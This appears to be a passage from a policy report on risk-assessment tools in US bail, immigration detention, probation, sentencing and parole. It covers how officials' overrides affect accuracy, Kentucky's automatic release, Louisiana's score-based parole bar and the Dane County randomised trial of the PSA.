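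Officers could have offset the change by overriding the tool more, but they did so only slightly more often. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. The agency had also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so the tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Hausman reports that before the change, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. He knows of no criminal court where judges accept detention recommendations so completely. One likely reason is that officers answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. The law may also explain part of the difference, since Koulish and Evans estimate that detention is mandatory for about 18% of people in ICE custody.

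The drop in releases is proportionally about as large as the rise in Kentucky. But Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time as its recommendations, and Hausman agrees that he cannot separate the effects of the new flight-risk scores and the loss of the release option. The study is therefore strong evidence that an agency can change detention policy by editing its software, but weaker evidence about the effect of recommendations alone.

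*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) reports that officers began to dissent from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, soon after President Trump's inauguration, and that the June change to the tool made the new policy official. Some of the move towards detention had therefore started before anyone altered the tool. This doesn't undermine Hausman's estimate, which rests on the sudden break in June, but it means the software was only one part of a broader change in policy.

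Kentucky's legislature changed its recommendations through a public law, whereas ICE changed its tool without any comparable public decision. Hausman suggests that agencies should be as open about policy changes made through software as about any others.

### How officers' objections changed the tool

Officers also influenced the tool itself. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the tool. Officers and supervisors who disagreed with a recommendation had to enter an explanation, so the data show how often they disagreed and with which kinds of rating.

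Officers dissented more often when the tool rated someone low risk than when it rated someone high risk. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Koulish and Calvo treat this gap as a measure of what they call punitive bias. The gap could also arise if the tool underestimated some people's risk, but that would not easily explain why officers' overall dissent rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

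The agency said it wanted to reduce dissent, and Koulish and Calvo describe how it repeatedly added, removed and reweighted items to bring the tool closer to its users' preferences. The later journal version of *The Human Factor* found that larger gaps in dissent between low- and high-risk ratings led to more punitive scoring in later versions of the tool. Political pressure might have caused both the dissent and the edits, so it is hard to tell how much the officers' objections mattered on their own. But given the agency's aim, they probably played a part.

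Agencies often revise tools in response to their users, and overrides can reveal mistakes. But an override shows only that someone disagreed with the tool. To find out whether the tool was wrong, the agency would have to check what happened to the people it released. If it adjusts the scores simply to reduce disagreement, the scores will reproduce its officers' habits, and a low override rate will then look like proof that the tool is accurate.

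These edits also made it harder to tell prediction from policy. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the tool's scoring rules and concluded that political preferences drove them more than risk did. They argue that the tool thereby lost its constitutional basis. In their later article, Koulish and Evans found that the tool assigned most "high" flight-risk ratings automatically to people in fast-track deportation proceedings, even to asylum seekers who had family in the United States and good reasons to attend their hearings. In Kentucky, it was plain to see that the legislature had changed the recommendation and left the score alone, but an ICE officer who saw "high" could easily mistake a policy about a category of people for a prediction about the person.

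By 2019, ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level. The pattern largely continued under the next administration. According to HSToday, a trade publication, government auditors found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining. The auditors sampled 266 of those releases and concluded that staff had not sufficiently justified 190 of them.

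The audit, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, recommended a formal policy on how officers document their reasons, especially when they depart from the tool's recommendation. Better records would help anyone evaluating the tool. But if a tool never recommends release, a rule like this puts most of the extra paperwork on officers who release people.

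## What happens when overrides are free, restricted or impossible?

A Kentucky judge could set aside a recommendation by saying "flight risk" to an officer on the phone. In US immigration detention, an officer who wanted to release someone against the tool's advice had to get the decision past a supervisor. Agencies can make overrides as easy or as hard as they like. Running roughly from loose to tight, the main options are:

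| Rule | Example | Cost to someone who disagrees with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Free departure | Kentucky judges before June 2011, who heard a risk level with no direction on how to use it | None, apart from possible blame later |
| A stated reason | Kentucky judges after June 2011 | A few words |
| A supervisor's approval | US federal probation officers | A request, often a written case, and the chance of a refusal |
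| A numerical limit | Virginia's 15% cap | Little at first, but each override uses up part of the agency's allowance |
| A mandatory override for listed offences | San Francisco's charges that led straight to "Release Not Recommended" | None for staff who want the stricter result, but staff who agree with the score cannot restore it |
| No override | Kentucky's Administrative Release and Louisiana's parole rule, both described below | The decision-maker cannot depart at all |

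Making overrides harder discourages officers who only mildly disagree with the tool. It doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones, because an officer who is confident and wrong will still fill in the form. Even when the paperwork is the same in both directions, fear of blame makes officers more reluctant to lower a person's risk level than to raise it.

### What do overrides do to accuracy?

The largest studies of this question come from US federal probation, where officers score people with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). It adds up points for 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment, drug problems and attitude to supervision. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at one of four risk levels, from low (5 points or fewer) to high (13 or more). The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

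*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes fairly demanding override rules. Overrides should be rare, and a supervising officer has to approve each one. Judicial policy lists four groups for whom officers may depart from the score: people classified as sex offenders, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An officer who departs from the score for any other reason has to write a comprehensive justification.

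Officers still used overrides regularly, and nearly always to raise the level. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017, and found that officers overrode the score for 10.6% of them. In the 2016 study of 58,524 assessments, officers overrode the score for 12.5% of people rated low but only 0.2% of people rated high, who could only move down. Overrides doubled the share of people at the highest level, from 5.7% to 11.4%.

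Much of this came from a policy on sex offences. Officers changed the level for 77% of people convicted of these offences, usually to the highest level. The policy recommends starting these people at that level while the officer reviews the case, so the overrides were closer to a mandatory rule than to individual judgement.

The other overrides were discretionary and depended more on the officer. Cohen and colleagues sorted the written reasons for them and found that the most common was drug or alcohol problems, at 35%. Officers also cited poor compliance, employment and criminal history. The PCRA already awards points for all of these, so the officers may have counted the same facts twice, as Green and Chen's online participants did. Other reasons, such as electronic monitoring or unpaid financial penalties, seem to relate more to an officer's workload than to the risk of a new crime.

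After the overrides, the risk levels predicted new arrests less well than before. In the 2020 study, 15.0% of people with an override had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample. Officers had mostly raised the levels of people who were less likely than average to have a new arrest, as the tool had predicted. The 2016 study found that people with overrides had new arrests at about the same rate as others at their original level. The closer supervision that follows an override might have prevented some arrests, making the officers' worries look exaggerated, but it would have to be remarkably effective to produce that result if the officers had been right about the risk.

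Cohen and colleagues also summarise studies of the Level of Service tools, a family of risk tools with adult and youth versions. Three Canadian studies, by Wormith and colleagues (2012), Schmidt and colleagues (2016), and Guay and Parent (2018), found much the same thing:

| Study | People | Override rate | Direction | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues | 26,150 adults | 35.1% for sex crimes, 15.1% for other crimes | Up for 14.9% of people, down for 1.6% | Worse on every measure of reoffending |
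| Schmidt and colleagues | 388 young people | 74% for sex offences, 41.6% for other offences | All up | Worse for violent, nonviolent and sexual reoffending |
| Guay and Parent | 3,646 adults | 6.5% | Up for 93 people, down for 144 | Worse among people with an override |

Another study by Wormith's group found that overrides reduced accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. In Ohio, staff used a different tool for 11,008 young people and overrode it in 7% of cases. Accuracy fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

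Officers in Guay and Parent's study lowered more risk levels than they raised. If their only fault were excessive caution, these overrides should have improved the predictions. The study covered only 237 people, but its result suggests that officers may be worse than the tool at ranking people by risk, whether they raise or lower the level.

An override that lowers accuracy can still be defensible if the officer is weighing harm as well as risk, for instance because another sex offence would do serious harm even if unlikely. But federal policy justifies overrides on the ground that the PCRA has misjudged someone's risk of reoffending, and by that standard the overrides did badly. If officials want closer supervision for certain offences because of the harm involved, they could set a separate minimum level of supervision without changing the risk level.

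These studies also can't show whether the paperwork helped, because the data leave out overrides that officers decided not to request or that supervisors refused. But supervisors evidently approved many overrides that made the predictions worse.

### Kentucky releases people without asking a judge

Kentucky tried the strictest kind of rule favouring release. The protocol mentioned earlier, which lets pretrial staff release some people without calling a judge, is part of the state's Administrative Release programme, which counties adopted between September 2013 and January 2017. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, reports that the programme was meant to save resources for higher-risk cases.

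A case had to meet three conditions:

- It began with an ordinary arrest, and not, for example, with a warrant for missing court.
- Every charge was on a list of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without a licence.
- The person's combined PSA score was below 8, on a scale from 2 to 12.

About 21% of cases met all three criteria. The list of charges excluded the most people, since all charges were eligible in only 34% of cases.

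The combined score appears to be the sum of the PSA's scores for missed court and new arrest. Under a binding rule, the hypothetical 22-year-old shoplifter from earlier in the report would then have a total of 4 + 5 = 9 and go before a judge. If staff left out his pending trespassing case because they couldn't confirm it was open, his total would be 4 + 3 = 7, and he would go home.

To measure the programme's effects, Albright compared eligible and ineligible cases in the same county, before and after it began:

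*effect = (change among eligible cases) − (change among ineligible cases)*

In the counties that joined in January 2017, release on recognizance rose from 20% to 90% of eligible cases and hardly changed for ineligible ones, so the estimated effect was about 70 percentage points. The rate fell short of 100% mostly because the court data lacked some facts that affected eligibility, so Albright had to infer who qualified. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the programme, which seems reasonable because their release rates had moved in parallel beforehand.

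The average effects across 99 counties were:

| Outcome for eligible people | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | Up 50.5 percentage points, from 19.8% |
| Money bail | Down 20.6 points, from 32.9% |
| Release within a day of arrest | Up 13.7 points, from 76% |
| Total hours in jail | Down 43% |
| Missed court | Up 3.3 points |
| New arrest before trial | Up 0.7 points, not statistically significant |

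For every 1,000 eligible people, 137 more got out of jail within a day, about 33 more missed court, and perhaps seven more had a new arrest. Albright calculates that the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date, or roughly 860 fewer days per 1,000 people.

These effects look much larger than those of Kentucky's 2011 recommendation, which raised release without money bail by about 15 points. Part of the difference arises because the outcomes are defined differently. Before Administrative Release, many eligible people received unsecured bail, which requires no payment up front but may have to be paid if the person misses court or commits a crime. Moving them to release on recognizance accounts for about 30 of the 50 points. For money bail alone, the binding rule still had the larger effect, cutting its use by 63%, compared with about 22% for the recommendation.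 But the binding rule applied to less serious cases, where judges might also have followed a recommendation more readily.

Some of the benefit came from people not having to wait for a judge. Compared with unsecured bail, automatic release got them out sooner, and Albright found almost no effect on misconduct. Replacing money bail, typically a few hundred dollars, involved a harder trade-off. Of the people who would otherwise have faced money bail, 47% got out within a day when they otherwise would not have. But 12% of those who would have come to court now missed a hearing, and 4.6% of those who would have avoided a new arrest now had one. The arrest estimate is statistically significant under only some of Albright's methods. The programme's small average effect on arrests therefore shouldn't reassure a court that relies on money bail much more than Kentucky did.

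Police could have got around the rule by adding a charge that wasn't on the list. Albright found no signs of manipulation by police or pretrial officers when the programme began, and no increase in the number of arrests. Judges kept some control over cases where a judge had already written a bail amount on the arrest warrant, because the pretrial officer couldn't release the person and had to send the case to a judge.

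### Louisiana bars people from parole

Louisiana's rule works in the other direction, allowing parole only for people whom the state's risk tool rates low risk. In 2024, when the law was new, prison officials wrote to tell Calvin Alexander that he was no longer eligible for parole, two months before he was due to appear before the board. The tool had rated him a moderate risk. ProPublica reported his case in April 2025 with Verite News, a New Orleans newsroom. Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment.

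The corrections department and Louisiana State University built the tool, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a $1.75 million federal grant to identify which prisoners most needed classes, counselling or treatment. Most of its factors are past facts that a prisoner cannot change by improving himself, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. The parole board began to consider the scores in 2018, when they could help a prisoner as well as harm him. LSU describes a man who left prison after 44 years partly because his score was low.

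A low rating had been part of the state's parole law for longer than that. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010) includes it in a list of conditions. Under the law as printed in Justia's *2013 Louisiana Laws* (2013), parole normally needed all three votes on a three-member panel, but an easier route needed only two. The low rating seems to have been one of the conditions for the easier route, so a person with a higher rating could still win parole with a unanimous vote. Alonzo Allen did so in 2021, with the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar record. At his hearing, a board member asked whether the tool might be wrong. By April 2025, Allen had gone nearly four years without breaking the terms of his parole.

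The 2024 bill, *SB No. 5*, kept the wording about the low rating but required everyone seeking parole to have that rating and receive a unanimous vote. The current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, also requires three years without a major disciplinary offence and completion of programmes such as job training and, where relevant, drug treatment. Efforts at rehabilitation therefore still count, but they can't make up for a moderate score. Even with a low score, a prisoner is refused parole if one member votes against it.

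The statute requires only a validated tool that the head of the corrections department has approved. It does not name TIGER or define "low", so the department could admit or exclude thousands of people by choosing another tool or changing a cut-off, without a vote in the legislature.

### How much did the score matter?

According to the corrections department, about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score.

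The overall fall in parole was much larger. ProPublica found that the board paroled 185 people in the first two years under Governor Jeff Landry, who took office in January 2024, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from 48% to 26%. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases, so fewer hearings account for roughly 515 of the 673 lost releases and a stricter board for the other 158.

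The score explains only part of the 78% drop. Hearings also fell because the law lengthened the required period of good behaviour from one year to three. An earlier reform had temporarily increased the number of people eligible, and by 2020 that group was shrinking. The old rules still applied for the first seven months of Landry's term. Other explanations for the stricter votes include the new requirement for unanimity and the governor's appointment of five of the seven members.

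The rule remained in force in 2026. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) included shifting the board's power to an algorithm among the governor's policies. *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a review of that year's legislative session by Parole Project, a group that helps people leaving prison, lists several changes to parole and medical release but none to the low-risk requirement. *Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026), which took effect on 1 August, rewrote the parole rules for people who offended as juveniles and kept the requirement for them. The number of people affected should shrink, because the state has abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024.

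The legislature also made an exception to its own rule in 2025, when it created a special panel to parole prisoners for deportation. ProPublica reports that this panel can ignore both the disciplinary record and the risk score. That August, it released nine men within minutes of taking up each case, and only one of them had been eligible for ordinary parole. The board's director argued that parole for deportation is fundamentally different from release into the community. That is a fair distinction, but the board still can't set the score aside for an individual prisoner, as lawmakers can for a whole category of people.

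### The case for and against binding rules

The strongest practical argument for a binding rule is that decision-makers can't ignore it, whereas they often ignore recommendations. A rule also treats people with the same score and charge alike, works quickly, and relieves individual officials of blame. The override studies also support a binding rule, since departures from a tool make its predictions worse on average.

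Binding rules don't always have large effects, however. In 2023, Illinois became the first state to abolish money bail, after campaigners sought a rule that judges could not avoid. Albright cites a study by Sims that found daily jail populations fell by 16 to 18%, less than people expected. The law abolished money bail but not detention before trial. When a rule forbids one option, judges can still choose among the others, whereas Administrative Release specified exactly what would happen to each eligible person.

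There was also an efficiency argument for Louisiana's rule. State Senator Patrick McMath, who sponsored it, said that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. But ProPublica found that the number of cases before the board had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which makes the argument much weaker.

The main objection to binding rules is that a score describes a group. If 40 out of 100 people with a given rating will reoffend, the score doesn't show which 40, and a binding rule prevents anyone from using other evidence to find out. Overrides may be bad on average and still include a few cases where the score leaves out something important.

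Sonja Starr, a law professor, told ProPublica that Louisiana's rule may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a sentence after the fact, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. Megan Stevenson, an economist who studies criminal justice, objected to the use of work history and drug convictions, which count against people from poor or heavily policed neighbourhoods. A prisoner who can't lower his score also has less reason to behave well or take classes.

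### Should a tool release people but never detain them?

The Partnership on AI's 2019 report proposed a middle course, accepting that courts might reasonably use tools to release more people automatically before trial, but opposing their use to detain anyone without a prompt individual hearing. Louisiana does almost the reverse, letting a score keep a person in prison without a hearing but requiring a hearing before anyone is released on the basis of a score.

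The proposal fits what is known about officials' mistakes. Albright found that judges had released only 19.8% of eligible people on recognizance, even though the charges were minor and the scores low. A rule that forces release counteracts the caution that comes from judges' fear of blame, while one that forces detention adds to it. The rule against lenient overrides would also ban a practice that is already rare, at least among federal probation officers, who lowered the risk level for only one in 500 people rated high.

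A rule that releases prisoners also produces evidence for judging it, because the state can see who reoffends, but nobody can count how many of the prisoners barred from parole in Louisiana would have stayed out of trouble. Allen's record is encouraging, but he is one man, and the board chose him. According to the state's figures, 22.2% of people released on parole reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full terms. Boards pick the prisoners who seem safest, so these figures don't settle how the barred prisoners would have behaved, though they do suggest that the old board wasn't choosing badly.

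Some objections to the proposal are serious. Mistaken releases can harm other people, who have no more say in the decision than a person wrongly detained. Kentucky's results cover people with minor charges and low risk scores, so they would not justify automatically releasing people charged with violent crimes. A release rule can also widen a racial gap without making anyone worse off, if one group more often has the short criminal record needed to qualify.

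In Kentucky, the amounts that ineligible people had to pay for release did not change. This suggests that judges did not become harsher toward people who failed to qualify, as they might have if they assumed that the safe people had already qualified.

Keeping a sentenced person in prison differs from jailing someone before trial, and defenders of Louisiana's rule could argue that it doesn't detain anyone, because a court has already imposed the sentence and parole is a form of leniency. But the Partnership also objected to continued detention, and for Alexander the score meant up to five more years in prison. A hearing would have cost the state little by comparison, and the board could still have denied him parole.

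The case against automatic detention is stronger than the case for automatic release. A hearing is a modest safeguard against long and possibly pointless imprisonment, whatever the charge. Whether automatic release is justified depends more on which charges qualify, where the cut-off lies and what judges were doing before. A state that wanted to extend it could raise the cut-off by one point and follow the newly eligible people for a year before deciding whether to raise it again.

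## What happened when courts gave judges a risk tool?

Researchers have studied how judges respond to risk tools in real courts in three US states. In Kentucky and Virginia, they compared decisions before and after the state introduced a tool or made it compulsory. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they ran a randomised trial, which gives much stronger evidence.

### Kentucky's early gains

Kentucky has had some form of pretrial tool since the 1970s. Its June 2011 law required judges to consider the risk level and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could easily override that default.

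Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published a study of the law's effects in 2018. According to The Intercept, release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

The number of people released changed much less. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had followed every recommendation. Within a couple of years, the share released was lower than before the reform.

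A 13-point rise in one measure and a 4-point rise in the other are compatible because many of the people who now avoided money bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway. Avoiding bail saved them money, which matters to a poor family, but it didn't increase the number of people released.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed in Kentucky at about the same time. The law replaced arrests with citations for many misdemeanors, which probably left a larger share of people in jail on serious charges and would make the reform look less effective than it was. Kentucky also stopped using its old checklist in about mid-2013, so judges did not have the same tool throughout.

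The fading still means that a short evaluation of a new tool can overstate its long-run effect. A study that stopped after a year would have found a sizeable increase in release without money bail that looked lasting. Albright's estimate of the effect of Kentucky's recommendations, described earlier, uses data only up to mid-2013, so it may also be larger than the long-run effect.

Judges varied widely around the statewide average. The median judge granted release without money bail to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, but some judges granted it to more than 70% and others almost never granted it.

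### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia's sentencing tool is unrelated to the VPRAI that its pretrial officers complete. In the 1990s, the state lengthened sentences for violent offenders and required people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85% of their terms. The legislature worried that this would fill the prisons, so it asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool that could identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk. Judges could then divert them from jail or prison. Virginia tested the tool in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002.

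The tool applies only to people convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence who have no violent conviction and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. For someone facing jail, diversion means probation or another sanction in the community. For someone facing prison, it can also mean a shorter term in jail, so a person can count as both diverted and incarcerated.

Stevenson and Doleac found almost no change in either figure among the people eligible for the tool:

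| | Before statewide adoption | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 34% | 33% |
| Incarcerated | 81% | 82% |

If judges had followed all the recommendations, the diversion rate would have risen by up to 25%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion, not far above the 33% for everyone eligible. Among those recommended, the share diverted ranged from around 20% for the strictest judges to almost 70% for the most lenient. *Judging Risk*, which also analyses Virginia's sentencing data, likewise found that judges' use of the tool varied widely.

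A shortage of alternatives to jail, such as treatment programmes, might explain some of this. But diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties, where alternatives should be easier to find.

Judges did respond to the tool, even though the averages stayed flat. In a fuller analysis, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that after the tool arrived, people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. If the scores predicted reoffending well, this change should have reduced it, because the people most likely to reoffend were now locked up for longer. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, as they had with Kentucky's recommendations.

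### Why did better predictions not reduce reoffending?

One reason is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants. Youth is one of the most important inputs to the score, because young people reoffend more often. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they see young people as less to blame.

Suppose a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old steal the same goods and have the same record, but the tool recommends diversion only for the 45-year-old. A judge who also diverts the 20-year-old might accept the tool's estimate of his risk but think he deserves a second chance. An analyst who looked only at reoffending would record the decision as a mistake.

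Stevenson and Doleac argue that, for this reason, earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a more general "omitted payoff problem", in which a judge's decision reflects goals that the researcher has not measured. This problem is worse at sentencing than at bail because a sentence is supposed to reflect blame and deterrence as well as risk.

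A tool can also achieve less if judges refuse to hold youth against a defendant, because they discard one of the score's best predictors. The tool's makers could leave age out, but the predictions would be less accurate. Or they could tell judges to follow the score regardless, which would mean jailing more young people.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated that second option. In the published study (2024), they report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. In the working paper, the largest change was a rise in incarceration for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation also showed slightly more reoffending. That last result is the least certain, and may be too low, because it relies on the shortcut described earlier, which treats people in jail like released people with the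 same score.

The results on race are mixed. The working paper found no evidence that the tool affected racial disparities statewide, but in the courts that seemed to use it most, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants. Those courts had chosen to use the tool more, though, and may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the simulation, full adherence might have increased racial disparities slightly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' departures from the tool tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences, whereas a defendant's age, marriage or job tended to bring leniency. More adherence would therefore remove one source of disparity but might add another.

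### A randomised trial in Dane County

Virginia adopted its tool everywhere at once, so any other change in sentencing over the same years could hide or mimic its effects. The Dane County trial avoids this problem because the judge received the PSA report only in even-numbered cases. According to Imai and colleagues, only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so a prosecutor couldn't time a case to get or avoid the report.

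With or without the report, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and how long they had lived in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or earlier offences.

Researchers enrolled cases for about 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover the first 12 months of cases, with a year of follow-up for each, which is around 40% of the total. They include only the first hearing for each person, which gives 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from the counts that Imai and colleagues published:

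| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge ordered a signature bond in 705 cases in each group. On these figures alone, the report appears to have made no difference to the judge's decisions.

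The PSA report did change some decisions, however. The version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* published in 2025 reports that the judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the report raised the rate of agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of signature bonds did not change, so the changed decisions must have roughly cancelled out. In about 50 of the 948 cases, the judge followed a recommendation that he or she would otherwise have gone against. The report led to a signature bond for around half of those people and cash bail for the other half.

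Imai and colleagues found hints that the changes differed between men and women. From their counts, 79% of women received a signature bond without the report and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% of men. The report seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men with high scores. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. Each group contained only about 200 women, and the researchers call the gender results suggestive.

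### What counts as a correct decision?

The researchers wanted to know whether the report improved the judge's decisions, which requires a definition of a good one. They judge each decision by how the person would behave on a signature bond. With new crime as the outcome, there are four possibilities:

| Decision | Person would commit a new crime on a signature bond | Person would not |
|---|---|---|
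| Signature bond | Error (false negative) | Correct |
| Cash bail | Correct | Error (false positive) |

They then add up the errors:

*total error = share of false negatives + c × share of false positives*

Here *c* is the harm of an unnecessary cash bail order divided by the harm of a release followed by a new crime. If the two harms are equal, *c* is 1 and the total is the share of wrong decisions.

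The selective label problem described earlier hides false positives, but the trial still makes it possible to compare them between the two groups. The groups differ only by chance, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is a visible success, or cash bail, which is a hidden error. If one group has a larger share of visible successes, its share of hidden errors must be smaller by the same amount.

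In the published counts, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge did not have the PSA report, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge had it. The report therefore reduced unnecessary cash bail by about 0.7 percentage points, although no one can identify the people who benefited. The share who received a signature bond and then committed a crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. If both kinds of error count equally, the judge's error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the report.

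A difference that small could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error on this simple calculation is about seven points either way. The 2025 paper used slightly updated data and a more sophisticated method, and found no significant change in total errors, false negatives or false positives. The same was true when men, women, white people and non-white people were analysed separately.

The researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise. The estimates rule out a large change in bail decisions, but they probably don't rule out an improvement or decline of a few points. In a court with thousands of cases a year, a change of that size could still affect many people.

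### What does the measure leave out?

The measure's biggest omission is the effect of cash bail itself. In the published counts, 110 of the 481 people who received cash bail (23%) later committed a new crime, so they must have been free at some point. Most of them would presumably have done the same on a signature bond. In those cases, the measure counts cash bail as correct even though it did not prevent the crime. The researchers acknowledge this limit and explain that judging a decision by its results under both kinds of bail would require stronger assumptions.

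The measure also doesn't distinguish between cash bail of $500 and $50,000, or between a night in jail and three months. A person who can pay cash bail goes home, and someone with a signature bond may stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. In the main results, a new shoplifting offence counts the same as a new robbery.

The design also has a weakness, because the same judge heard cases with and without the report. A judge who learned from the even-numbered cases which facts raised a score could have used that knowledge in the odd-numbered ones, so the comparison would understate the tool's effect. The researchers tried to limit the problem by using only first arrests, and found no sign of it in the data. Such learning still seems the most plausible way the trial could have missed a real benefit, but the judge would have had to learn quickly.

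All of this trial's results come from only one county, and the 2025 paper presents them as an illustration of its statistical method while the full data are pending.

### Would the PSA do better alone?

If the judge's overrides were making decisions worse, following the PSA every time should produce better ones. The trial never let the PSA decide a case, but staff had calculated its recommendation for everyone. The remaining difficulty was that when the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, no one knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA consistent with the data.

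Over that whole range, following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, with generally no clear difference in false negatives. For non-white people, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher than that of the judge working without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* concludes that the PSA alone classifies worse than the judge. That is a fair summary of the false positives (unnecessary cash bail orders), but which performs better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge does clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Many people would consider the new crime worse, and with that weighting there is no clear difference between the two. The PSA never did clearly better, even when the researchers counted a new crime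 as 100 times as bad as unnecessary cash bail.

The comparison also tests Dane County's decision matrix as much as the PSA's predictions. If the county had recommended cash bail only for scores of 6 or higher, instead of 5 or higher, the same predictions would have led to fewer unnecessary cash bail orders and more releases followed by crimes. Similarly, an earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county considers new offences and missed hearings very harmful.

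The researchers also looked for cases in which seeing the report would help the judge. The best rule they found was to show it only when the person had a violence flag and fairly high scores on both of the other scales. Compared with never showing it, this would prevent about one error in every 100 cases.

The researchers also tried replacing the PSA with Llama 3, an open large language model that newer systems have since overtaken. They gave it the same facts that go into the PSA, without the police accounts or the lawyers' arguments, and asked for a decision on each person. It imposed even more unnecessary cash bail than the judge in every group they examined. This result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file.

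### What do the other studies add?

Dane County ran the first randomised trial of a risk tool's effect on judges, although researchers in New York and Philadelphia ran experiments with bail guidelines decades ago. Nearly all the other evidence is observational. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its results as odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, both statistically significant.

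The first of these reductions is not trivial, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call them small. If half of a group would go to jail without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 implies that about 39% would with one. A reoffending rate of 30% would fall to about 27%.

The quality of the evidence is a better reason for doubt. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Places often adopt a tool as part of a larger reform, so a simple comparison cannot separate the tool's effects from those of the other changes.

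New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. Stevenson and Doleac contrast this with Kentucky and Virginia, and suggest that judges' incentives explain part of the difference. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and both governors in this period supported the reform. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. This explanation is plausible, but the three states differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. Other parts of New Jersey's reform may have caused most of the drop.

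Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 2024 review of 21 articles, in which Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic disparities. Lawson's team also reported a shortage of good studies.

### Do the tools add little, or do judges ignore them?

These effects may be modest because the tools give judges little new information, or because courts let judges set aside tools that could do much more. Stricter override rules would be pointless in the first case but the obvious remedy in the second.

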